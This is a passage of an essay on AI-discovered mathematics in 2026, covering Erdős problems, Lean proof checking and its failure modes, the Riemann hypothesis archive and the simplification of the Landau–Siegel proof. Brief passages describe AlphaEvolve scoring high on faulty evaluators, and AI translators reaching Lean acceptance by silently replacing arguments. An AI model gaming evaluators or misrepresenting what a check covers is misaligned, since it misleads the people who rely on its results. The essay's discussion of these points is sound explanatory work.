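A model can also search across problems. Someone gives it hundreds of open questions and sees which ones it can answer.

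The mathematician Paul Erdős left thousands of questions, which have become the standard source of problems for these searches. In May 2026, researchers reported a trial of *formal proof search*, in which AI agents write proofs in Lean and keep only those that its checker accepts. The agents solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%) and 44 of 492 conjectures (8.9%) from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue of number patterns.

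These rates describe the agents of last spring, and stronger models have appeared since.

Language models can solve some Erdős problems, surely in part because there are so many. Experts can't have worked hard on thousands of questions, so some stayed open only because hardly anyone tried them. Most also take only a sentence or two to state and need few definitions, which makes them easy to put in a prompt or translate into Lean. Models may have done better on the OEIS conjectures for a similar reason, since many come from people who noticed a pattern in a list of computed terms, wrote it down and moved on.

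The most important success was on the *unit distance problem*, which many people had worked on, so neglect can't explain it. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 unit apart, and conjectured that the largest possible number grows only barely faster than n. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls it the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and reports that it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. A model trained on a wide range of work from every branch has an advantage in making such connections.

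Erdős's conjecture is about growth as the number of points increases, so no single arrangement of points could have refuted it. The counterexample had to cover larger and larger sets of points without end. In that respect it is more like a construction than like the Jacobian map, which is one object.

### How to count a success

The model solved nine Erdős problems and failed on the other 344. A short proof among the nine might look like a remarkable insight if you read it alone. Given the failures, it seems more likely that the problem was easier than its reputation, especially since a person could have found a short proof by spending a few weeks on it. The cost of the nine solutions also includes all the failed attempts.

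Lean accepted the proofs of the nine theorems, so the 344 failures don't make them any less valid. The failures do matter for judging how good the model is and how likely it is to solve a particular problem. In May, 2.5% was a reasonable first guess at that likelihood. OpenAI announced ten further advances on 1 August, including solutions to three more Erdős problems, but a list of successes isn't enough to calculate a success rate.

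Selecting successes from many attempts is riskier when only tests support the results. If a model proposed formulas for 500 sequences, and each formula had a 1% chance of being wrong but still fitting all the known terms, about five false formulas would look just like discoveries. A proof or certificate rules out this kind of error however many attempts are made, which is why wide search suits elliptic curves and polynomials so well. The trillions of curves that Elkies and Klagsbrun rejected don't weaken their result, because the question was whether a curve of that rank exists.

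### What remains for other people to use

The searches leave behind very different things:

| Result | What remains | What people can do with it without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Elkies's family | Formulas in t | Generate curves with 17 points each |
| Curves of rank 30 to 32 | Data | Check them, and use them as inputs to theorems |
| The 25,000 polynomials | Data | Look up a polynomial for any group on the list |
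| Nine Erdős and 44 OEIS solutions | Theorems with formal proofs | Cite them and build on them |
| The unit distance counterexample | A theorem and a method | Try the method on other problems |

Search code would belong between the data and the formulas. If Alpöge and Howell released the program that found their two curves, other people could run it on new families without a model, which they can't do with the curves alone.

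Data can yield further results when someone has a rule to apply to it. Costa and Lozano-Robledo have an algorithm that takes an elliptic curve and produces a sequence of whole numbers d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on. If you allow the coordinates of points to include the square roots of the first n of these numbers, as well as fractions, the rank goes up by at least n. They prove this for every curve, so the rank-32 curve gives rank at least 33 with one square root and at least 34 with two. A curve with a higher rank would raise all of these figures. The numbers are enormous, with 22 digits for d₁ even when the curve is y² = x³ − 2, and the two mathematicians say such values are only of theoretical interest. They used Claude for code, examples and a literature review, but they had the main ideas before they started using language models.

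The unit distance result led to the most follow-up work. Within a few days of the announcement, people had used related techniques to solve other important problems, and within weeks mathematicians had substantially improved the result itself.

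## How machine-found programs and proofs are checked

Ho tested his rule for even grids at more than a hundred sizes. A few lines of Python confirm the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Park's general theorem has a written proof and a Lean proof. These checks establish different things, and each requires trust in something different.

| Check | What it establishes | What you have to trust |
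|---|---|---|
| Running a program on more cases | The answers are right at the sizes somebody tried | The checking code and its arithmetic |
| Checking a certificate | One particular object has the required properties | One short calculation |
| Reading a proof | The rule is right for every input in its range | The readers |
| Checking a formal proof | A precisely written statement follows from standard axioms | The proof checker, and whoever read the statement |

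None of these checks requires AI. People often use AI to write formal proofs and to help them read informal ones, but the checking programs are ordinary code.

### More cases, and arithmetic that goes wrong

Testing more cases is the easiest check and the weakest. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about where the zeros of the zeta function lie. Pagel notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) that computers had confirmed it for the first 12 trillion zeros before anyone had proved it. Mathematicians still called it a hypothesis, with good reason, because Pólya's conjecture had also held in every case checked before it was disproved.

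The checking code can also contain errors that small tests miss. Suppose a C program follows a route on Knuth's three-dimensional grid and counts the points in a signed 32-bit integer, which can hold numbers up to 2,147,483,647. The program works up to m = 1,290, where the grid has 2,146,689,000 points, but breaks at m = 1,291, so tests that stop at m = 200 would not catch the error.

Rounding is a more common trap. To check a point on an elliptic curve, a program may have to decide whether a very long number is a perfect square. Here are two ways to do that in Python:

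```
from math import sqrt, isqrt
n = 10**20 + 1
sqrt(n) == int(sqrt(n))     # True, which is wrong
isqrt(n)**2 == n            # False, which is right
```

The number n has 21 digits, and the usual format for decimals keeps about 16, so the final 1 is lost before `sqrt` runs. The other test uses only whole numbers and makes no error.

Program search makes faults in an evaluator more dangerous. AlphaEvolve, for example, got high scores from faulty evaluators. A separate checker for the finished object helps only if it doesn't repeat the evaluator's mistakes, so it should share no code with the evaluator and should use exact arithmetic.

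### Certificates and human readers

Several unrelated programs can check a certificate by running the same short calculation, so a false result would go undetected only if they all made the same mistake. But a rule for infinitely many sizes needs a proof, and if the proof is in ordinary language, you have to trust the people who checked it.

In October this year, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers at once. Three have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had a formal proof, according to Xena's post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog.

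OpenAI had already announced ten results on 1 August. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reviewed 18 assessments of them and found no surviving error in any main result. This does not mean that all ten proofs were fully verified. One reviewer could not completely check the proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture because parts of it were too compressed.

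Reviewers make mistakes too. An early audit wrongly reported an error in a proof about quantum information because the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol in a formula. The bar changes the symbol's meaning from the probability of success to the probability of failure.

### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, you write definitions, then a statement, then a proof, and all of them are code. These are definitions and a statement for the two-line rule on the flat grid:

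```
import Mathlib

def step (m : ℕ) (p : ZMod m × ZMod m) : ZMod m × ZMod m :=
  if p.1 + p.2 = 0 then (p.1 + 1, p.2) else (p.1, p.2 + 1)

def Visits (m : ℕ) (p : ZMod m × ZMod m) : Prop :=
  ∃ t < m^2, (step m)^[t] (0, 0) = p

theorem every_point (m : ℕ) (hm : 2 ≤ m) (p : ZMod m × ZMod m) :
    Visits m p := sorry
```

Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, and `ZMod m` is its name for the numbers 0 to m − 1 with wrap-around arithmetic. The coordinates of p are `p.1` and `p.2`, and `(step m)^[t] (0, 0)` is the point the route reaches from (0, 0) after t steps. So `Visits m p` means the route reaches p in fewer than m² steps. The theorem is that this holds for every point p whenever m is at least 2. There are m² points and only m² possible values of t, so the route visits each point exactly once. One more line would state that the route then returns to the start. `sorry` is Lean's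 placeholder for a missing proof.

The theorem needs the condition on m because `ZMod 0` in Mathlib is the infinite set of integers, with no wrapping, which makes the theorem false for m = 0.

Lean treats a proof much like a program. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* compares the statement to the declared type of a function and the proof to the function's body. For example, to prove that the route visits (1, 2) when m = 3, you supply t = 3 with evidence that 3 is less than 9 and that three steps from (0, 0) lead to (1, 2). A proof of the whole theorem is a function that produces a value of t and the corresponding evidence for every m and p. The code for that function is called a *proof term*.

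People and language models almost always write long proof terms using *tactics*, which are programs that build the terms for them. According to Lean's manual, a bug in a tactic doesn't threaten the system's soundness, because each finished term goes to the *kernel*, a small program that only checks proof terms.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Now change one definition and leave the theorem exactly as it was:

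```
def Visits (m : ℕ) (p : ZMod m × ZMod m) : Prop :=
  ∃ t q, (step m)^[t] q = p
```

The theorem now lets you choose any starting point q instead of (0, 0), so although it still looks like a claim that the route visits every point, you can prove it by starting at p and taking no steps. The complete proof is `⟨0, p, rfl⟩`, where `rfl` means that the two sides are equal by definition. The kernel correctly accepts this because the statement is true, but the statement would also be true of a rule that only went round the bottom row.

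*The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) deliberately misstates Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Karazoupis used this subtraction in place of an exact equation, which let the primes 3 and 3 count as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. Six kernels accepted the proof, but an exact test of 999,998 even numbers found that the pair was correct only for 6. Running cases is therefore still useful after a formal proof, because it tests whether the definitions mean what their author intended.

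Some misstatements of a problem are false, so nobody could prove them by accident. Xena gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero, which is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Misstatements that are easier than the real problem are dangerous because someone could prove one without noticing the error.

A Lean statement can also be correct but cover less than the paper it accompanies. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. The paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, comes with a Lean proof of one of its corollaries, and OpenAI had never claimed that the proof covered more. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports the same kind of gap in six OpenAI papers on four-dimensional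 spheres, dated 4 December. Lean accepted one counterexample to the smooth Poincaré conjecture, which is enough to disprove it, while the papers describe infinitely many.

Even a Lean proof of the right theorem doesn't show that the written proof it was translated from is correct. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean succeeds as soon as Lean accepts the result, even if the system repaired or replaced part of the argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can blow up. Readers can rely on such a theorem, but reusing the paper's method still requires checking the written proof.

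### When the checker is wrong

People have also exploited Lean's kernel, the program that checks its proofs, with help from AI. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the "disproof", and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

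*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof was invalid because it relied on a missing check in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda. It adds that nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before the kernel bug was discovered. De Moura, who created Lean, released a fix for the kernel one hour after someone reduced the disproof to a short example.

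Paulson and de Moura disagree about how much independent checkers help. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. He compares using them to towing a spare car that breaks down too. De Moura answers that fooling both Lean's kernel and the independent checker nanoda took two different bugs, and that an up-to-date nanoda would have caught the error. He seems right in principle, but a capable model can look for a bug in each.

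Lean's developers responded with four additional kernels, the programs that check proofs, which *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced in October. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can never accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both con-leche and its proof under close human supervision. Con-ron, a translation of con-leche into Rust, guards against faults in Lean's compiler.

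Lean can speed up a long calculation by running it as compiled code and accepting the answer without checking it, so some proofs depend on the compiler being correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploited a case where the compiled code disagreed with Lean's own definition. For a short piece of text taken from an extremely distant position, the definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire text. That contradiction allowed a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the list for this one included the trusted calculation as an extra axiom. Park's Lean proof for every dimension also relies on the compiler for some calculations. This doesn't suggest that the proof is wrong, but it would be good to confirm those calculations in another way.

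For AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed, the Lean Language Reference recommends a stricter procedure. Someone trustworthy writes a *challenge file* containing the definitions and the statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof, as in the grid example. A tool called comparator then checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, that every definition behind it matches, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that all the chosen kernels accept it. Somebody still has to read the challenge file, and you still have to trust Lean's logic, comparator itself, and the sealed environment it runs in, and trust that the kernels don't all share a bug.

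### Seventeen million lines on the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced in a four-page note that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was a Lean archive of about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, and *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that there was no paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct.

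They could do this so quickly because they had very little to read. Experts had already carefully examined Mathlib's one-line statement of the hypothesis. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. (The function has no value at 1, but Lean needs every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one.) Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem had exactly this statement.

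Computers did the rest of the checking, and *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs each check and gives the commands for repeating it. The exported proof is a file of about 62 gigabytes. The proof checker Nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another checker, con-leche, accepted it in a little over three minutes on 64. The log also records that an older version of con-leche did not process one kind of definition in the proof, which is different from rejecting it. A third checker reached its time limit on five files, then accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. He used Claude to run the checks, but anyone whose computer has roughly 100 gigabytes of memory can type the same commands. In September, Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million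 lines, and Anthropic had to lend him a bigger computer.

Alpöge's archive also proves the corresponding hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. He wrote those statements himself, so readers can't rely on Mathlib's experts for them. In *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, pengowray finds that two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause to see what each clause excludes. In two of the statements, a condition requires the real part to be strictly greater than 0. They would be false if 0 were allowed, because some of these functions have zeros with real part 0. A kernel can't check whether a statement says what it is meant to say, so readers have to check that themselves. Here that means reading about twenty lines and the Mathlib definitions behind them.

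At first, the main thing a person can learn from the other 17 million lines of Lean is that the Riemann hypothesis is true. That is very useful, because mathematicians have spent a century proving theorems that assume it. But Pagel writes that no human has read the archive, and that Alpöge expects a readable version to run past 250,000 pages. That is about 68 lines of Lean per page, so writing the proof in ordinary language would hardly shorten it.

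Much of that length turned out to be unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all six kernels accepted the shorter proof after a five-hour run. He has also written a 265-page guide to the original proof with help from three AI systems. The guide is unfinished and so far explains only part of the proof, because it derives the hypothesis from thirteen assumptions that it takes from the Lean code without proving them.

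According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard thought that we learn nothing about mathematics from the Fermat archive. That is a fair view of a formal version of a theorem that people had already proved. The Riemann archive must contain new ideas, but they are difficult to find.

### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

One of OpenAI's ten August results disproved a conjecture by Alain Connes. From any group you can build a *von Neumann algebra*, an object from the theory of operators, and very different groups often give the same algebra. Connes conjectured that the algebra determines the group if the group has two technical properties, called ICC and property (T). OpenAI's model constructed an infinite family of different groups that have both properties and give the same algebra.

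OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding the ten solutions at roughly $2,000. The model also wrote a Lean proof of each result, with no `sorry` in any of them. People were still assessing the work in September.

That month J. L. Nielsen published a paper calling the Connes disproof invalid. Its abstract, which theHigherGeometer quoted on Mastodon, says that Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean and found "two independent paths to failure". Nielsen also formalized both obstructions in Lean and concluded that the conjecture was still open.

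Both sides had Lean proofs. If Lean is consistent and its kernel worked properly, the proofs can't both mean what their authors thought they meant. A kernel bug was possible, since OpenAI's files specified Lean 4.32.0, which predates the fix for the Collatz bug. Running the files in a newer version would test for that. Otherwise, at least one side's definitions had to differ from the standard ones, and the only way to find out whose was to read them. Nielsen was therefore right to look for a mismatch between the 37,000 lines of code and the original problem, because Lean can't detect one.

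The other evidence supports OpenAI's claim. Sienicki and Sienicki's audit includes one assessment of the Connes proof, which found the construction sound and raised mainly points of notation and presentation. One favourable report is weak evidence, but the case against the conjecture doesn't depend on it. In *ICC property (T) groups without W∗-superrigidity* (2026), Zhou, working separately with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, constructed two different groups with both properties and the same algebra, which is enough to refute the conjecture. MathWorld's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* now lists the conjecture as disproved.

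Nielsen's conclusion that the conjecture remains open is therefore wrong. The narrower objection to OpenAI's own construction is harder to dismiss completely, because Zhou's pair doesn't reproduce the infinite family, and as of 10 September the audit reported no reproduction by anyone else. OpenAI does not seem to have answered Nielsen publicly. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formal mathematics, lists a Lean version of Zhou's counterexample as conditional, meaning that it assumes some results without proving them. The argument would have been much easier to settle if both sides had accepted a short challenge file with the standard definitions before anyone checked a proof against it.

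### What to publish with a machine-found rule

An author can spare readers most of this work by publishing five things with the rule:

- The code, in a form short enough to read, with the versions of the language and libraries it needs.
- The range of inputs for which the rule should work, and separately the sizes at which somebody has tested it. Ho did this for his even-size rule, which starts at m = 8.
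- An independent checker that takes only the finished answer and uses exact arithmetic. For Knuth's problem, it would follow the three routes, count m³ different points on each, and confirm that no two routes share an arc.
- The statement in one precise sentence. If there is a Lean proof, the same statement should also be in a challenge file, with every definition that a person has to read.
- A proof that people can follow, or a plain admission that there isn't one yet. A formal proof should come as well if possible, as Morrison's did for Knuth's theorem within days, together with its list of axioms, the commands for checking it, and a note of anything in the paper that it doesn't cover.

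## How mathematicians simplify and reuse machine-found results

On 20 November 2026, the day Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Tao ranked it with two other new results by how "digested" they were, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A result about the Euler equations for fluids came first because it already had a proof written for people as well as a Lean version, and the Riemann hypothesis came last. To digest a proof, people look for its main idea, cut whatever that idea doesn't need, and try the idea on something else.

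The best-documented example began in early October, when OpenAI published a proof that *Landau–Siegel zeros* don't exist. Within about five weeks, mathematicians had shortened it to three pages.

### What a Landau–Siegel zero would be

Let d be a whole number that isn't a perfect square. Modulo an odd prime that doesn't divide it, d is either a square or a non-square. In the long run each happens for half the primes, but the split can be very uneven among the smallest primes. For example, −163 is a non-square modulo all eleven odd primes below 41.

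For each d, number theorists combine this information about all the primes into one function, an L-function, which is related to the zeta function. A Landau–Siegel zero would be a real number β, just below 1, at which one of these functions is zero. The closer β is to 1, the longer the uneven start lasts.

Giving each prime p the weight (log p)/p provides a way to measure the unevenness. The weights of all the primes up to x add up to roughly log x. Banks (2026), in *On the OpenAI proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist*, derives an inequality that shows how extreme the unevenness would be. If d is large and (1 − β) log |d| is 0.0001, then among the primes up to |d|^100, those modulo which d is a square carry only about 2% of the weight, and d is a non-square modulo nearly all the others. "What Siegel zeros say is, something crazy happens," Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal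 says in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on AI and mathematics.

Numerical checks made such zeros look unlikely, but nobody could rule them out, though Granville and many others had tried for decades. Carl Ludwig Siegel had proved a limit on how close β can come to 1, but his method gives no way to calculate the constant in that limit, and theorems that relied on his had the same defect.

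### Why the zeros can't exist

The proof shows that over a long enough range, the primes p for which d is not a square modulo p can't account for much more than half the weight. A zero would require them to account for nearly all of it.

The argument starts from a fact about powers, illustrated here with 1 + √2 and its *conjugate* 1 − √2, which has the sign of the root reversed. The third power of 1 + √2 is 7 + 5√2, and subtracting the conjugate gives 6 + 6√2, where both coefficients are divisible by 3. The fifth power is 41 + 29√2, and subtracting the conjugate gives 40 + 30√2, where both are divisible by 5. The same subtraction from the seventh power gives 238 + 170√2, but 170 isn't divisible by 7. The pattern holds for 3 and 5 because 2 is not a square modulo either of them, and it fails for 7 because 2 is a square modulo 7 (3² = 9, which leaves remainder 2).

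The same thing happens for every number u + v√d and every odd prime p modulo which d is a non-square. So each of these primes supplies factors of p, and if there were too many such primes, they would supply more factors than a number of limited size can hold. Granville (2026), in *Consequences of "No Siegel zeros"*, gives a version that goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a few times x numbers of the form u + v√d. Because u and v can both vary, none of these numbers has to be much larger than √x × |d|^(1/4).
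2. Fill a large square table with products of powers of these numbers and their conjugates, along with some derivatives, and take its determinant. Let S be the total of the powers of u + v√d over all the rows. Each power multiplies the size by at most about √x × |d|^(1/4), so the logarithm of the determinant is at most about S × (½ log x + ¼ log |d|).
3. For each non-square prime p, trade p-th powers for differences like 6 + 6√2, which are divisible by p. The trade doesn't change the determinant. A row with power i gives about i/p factors of p, so the primes together contribute about S times their total weight to the logarithm.
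4. A whole number other than zero can't be smaller than a number that divides it. (Multiplying the determinant by its conjugate makes it a whole number.) Dividing by S shows that the non-square primes up to x have a total weight of at most ½ log x + ¼ log |d|, plus smaller terms.

For x = |d|^100, that is barely more than half of log x. The zero in the example would have needed about 98%.

The argument fails if the determinant is zero, so Granville has to exclude that too. If it were zero, there would be a polynomial in two variables that vanished at every chosen number and its conjugate. Granville takes the largest non-square prime q up to x. Modulo q, the conjugate is the q-th power, so the polynomial turns into one with a single variable. It would then have more roots than its degree allows, which is impossible.

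### From nine pages to three

OpenAI's proof is only nine pages long, and Banks calls it terse. It uses √d and √2 together, which gives each number four coefficients, while the polynomials need only three variables. This difference can limit the non-square primes to about three-quarters of the weight, which is enough for a contradiction. But the proof also needs a lemma about fitting polynomials to points, and it gives no numerical constants. In his account of 11 October, Banks writes out every step and shows that (1 − β) log q is always at least 0.003, where q, the conductor, measures the size of d.

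*A simpler proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros* (Kerr, 2026) removes the determinant. Kerr counts the polynomials whose degree and coefficients stay below certain limits, then counts the lists of remainders their values can leave when divided by P, a huge product of powers of non-square primes. If those primes carry too much weight, there are more polynomials than lists, so two different polynomials must have the same list. The values of their difference are then divisible by P but too small to be anything except zero. David Masser's 1981 theorem shows that no polynomial of such low degree can vanish at that many points.

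Ben Green of the University of Oxford found a version that doesn't need √2. It uses derivatives instead and lowers the limit from three-quarters to a half, which is the best possible. Terence Tao published a sketch of the argument on 19 October and called Green's version "particularly elegant". Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, then produced a three-page proof. He says he was trying to use more elementary mathematics, and the proof was short as a result.

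The parts can also be recombined. *An explicit elementary proof of no Landau–Siegel zeros* (Guo, 2026) takes the counting from Kerr, the trade of powers from Green, and the argument about roots from a third preprint. The resulting proof uses no complex analysis and raises the constant to 0.01.

The people who explained how they worked all used AI, though in different ways:

| Version | Main change | Use of AI |
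|---|---|---|
| Banks | Every step written out, with constants | Claude wrote a report and an expanded draft; Banks then checked and rewrote it line by line |
| Green | No √2, and the best possible limit | Conversations with OpenAI's Astra model |
| Kerr | Counting in place of the determinant | ChatGPT helped with the mathematics and the writing |
| Barreto | Three pages, more elementary | Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 |
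| Granville | Sharper bounds and an application | Claude helped with technical details |

Green wrote that "no human originality is claimed", but this probably understates his contribution, since someone had to want a version without √2 and recognize a good one. Granville, by contrast, credits all the ideas in his paper to earlier papers, two colleagues and himself.

Kerr told Quanta Magazine that he generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks a model for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and returns to the model with questions when he gets stuck. He compares this to asking a human author to explain a paper.

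A number theorist can now read and check the proof on paper without a model, but nobody is known to have simplified it without one. I see no mathematical reason people couldn't have done so, since the tools are old and Masser's theorem had been in print for 45 years, but it would surely have taken them longer than five weeks.

### What people have built on the proof

The trick with powers also works beyond square roots. In a larger number system with several symmetries, raising to the p-th power acts like one of the symmetries modulo p. Scott Kominers observed that the same comparison of size and divisibility limits the weight of the primes belonging to any one type of symmetry.

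*Landau-Siegel zeros over a base field and effective Brauer-Siegel* (Banks, 2026) similarly extends Kerr's version to start from any number system of this kind instead of the ordinary fractions. Christopher Frei and Wataru Kai independently did much the same. Banks's version leads to a new form of the Brauer–Siegel theorem, which concerns how badly unique factorization can fail in such systems. The older theorem inherited Siegel's incalculable constant, but Banks's constants can be calculated for a wide class of systems.

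Granville's application is to *Linnik's theorem*. If Q and a have no common factor, the theorem guarantees that the list a, a + Q, a + 2Q and so on contains a prime below a constant times some fixed power of Q. Until recently the best known power was 5, with a difficult proof. Granville gets only 138, but his proof is elementary and somewhat simpler than the recent one that gave 350. He was preparing to teach analytic number theory the next semester, and a weaker theorem with an easier proof is useful for teaching.

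People can also use a theorem without understanding why it holds, provided they trust it. *The exceptional set of Goldbach numbers within the set of squares* (2026) starts from a 2023 formula with correction terms for possible zeros close to 1. One of OpenAI's October results implies that no zeros have real part above 7/8, so the correction terms disappear.

Tao (2026), in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, suggests another use, comparing the new proofs with each other. Gauss knew nine values of d for which the number system built from √−d has unique factorization, the largest being 163. Kurt Heegner proved in 1952 that there is no tenth. A very large tenth value would have produced a Landau–Siegel zero, so each new proof should give its own upper limit on d without Heegner's method. Tao asks people to use AI to work out these limits, since the calculations are tedious by hand. In the 1970s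 and 1980s, other methods gave limits of e^7000 and then e^55.

A rough calculation suggests how strong the new methods might be. For a tenth value of d, the L-function at 1 would equal π/√d, and Granville proves that it is at least about 1/(5 log d). If you ignore the error term, d can't exceed about 25,000, a range that a computer can check almost instantly. But the error term may be large for numbers of that size, and someone has to calculate it before this can become a proof.

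### Has anyone done this without AI?

There are few clear cases. The best is van Dobben de Bruyn's general theorem, which grew out of the Jacobian counterexample. But the machine had supplied only the map, and AI had also helped produce the geometric explanation that led to the question.

Other examples go less far. Knuth's census of cycle rules and Ellenberg's work on cap sets extended what a machine had found, but only within the same problem. Park had help from newer models throughout.

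There is no documented case of someone applying the idea behind the Landau–Siegel proof to a new problem without AI. Granville used Claude for his version of Linnik's theorem, and it isn't clear what part AI played in the work on other number systems. The lack of such a case doesn't show that people need AI for this work, because the proof is two months old and many mathematicians now use a model for routine steps whether or not they could manage without one.

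Failed attempts are even harder to find, because a mathematician who spends a month on a machine-written proof and gets nowhere has nothing to publish. The physicist Matt Strassler comes closest to describing one in a post that Planet Musings (2026) reprinted. He mentions a paper of more than 100 pages on simulating certain theories of particles, which its author had tried to convert from a model's output into readable form. Strassler thinks it could be very valuable but says he has no time to digest it. Failures of this kind, in which a reader never starts on the work, may well be the most common.

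### Theorems and understanding

OpenAI's October release contained 372 results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects their ideas to become useful once people understand them. This has happened with the Landau–Siegel proof, but that proof had unusual advantages. It was short, and many experts had already spent years on the question it settled, so plenty of people were able and eager to read it.

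Most of the other papers will have fewer such readers. Strassler writes that most of them are so long and technical that they "seem pretty useless", and that there are too few experts to check and condense them all. He worries about what happens if thousands more arrive every month. Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimization, puts the responsibility on OpenAI. In *This is normal bad work* (2026), she argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new and which are already known, and complains that OpenAI spread its 372 results over 719 PDF files without properly crediting ideas. In *oai-math-revised* (2026), Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues have invited students, professors and enthusiasts to rewrite the papers. If Aaronson is right, much depends on whether enough people do such work.

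The mathematician David Bessis opens *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) with William Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. Bessis's main example is a theorem of his own that was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it simple. He later used one of those definitions to settle a classical conjecture. He thinks the definitions were the better work, although settling the conjecture brought him more prestige.

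Bessis wrote this in April, months before the Landau–Siegel proof, which partly supports him. The theorem was redundant almost from the start, because OpenAI's release also included a much stronger result, which rules out zeros with real part above 7/8. Guo points out that this result already implies more than his own theorem. Mathematicians still worked on the weaker result because they wanted its method, but that method came from a machine. Bessis's argument shows why ideas matter more than theorems, but it doesn't show that people will supply those ideas.

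In *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Oxford professor András Juhász argues against proposals to keep AI away from certain problems so that people can solve them slowly. He writes that nobody would accept such a delay from cancer researchers who could have a cure in weeks, and that the same reasoning applies to mathematical problems if they matter to the public. He wants to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI make the discoveries.

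The loss he is asking people to accept is real. Granville found seeing the proof "quite emotional" because this was the problem he had really tried to solve. But within weeks he was writing a paper based on it, and other people had better theorems than before, which is roughly what Juhász predicts. Juhász himself says his argument depends on the model producing a proof that people can read and check, so that they can study its techniques. The nine pages on Landau–Siegel zeros barely met that condition, and the 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis didn't, at least when they appeared.

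Juhász and Bessis both want understanding, so they disagree less than they seem to. They differ more on what mathematicians lose when a machine proves a theorem first. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage is fairly relaxed about that loss. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026) thinks people who want personal glory from proving theorems have come at the wrong time, but those who want to understand have a lot to look forward to.

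Universities have mostly hired and promoted mathematicians for proving theorems. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving similar academic credit for new and compelling "motivated explanations". An anonymous early-career researcher, whose post Planet Musings also reprinted, doubts that this would work, because models already explain proofs very well when asked to go step by step. Kerr's way of working suggests that the researcher has a point. The researcher proposes instead to judge mathematicians by how well they explain the work to each other in person, at workshops where they can't use a model to answer.
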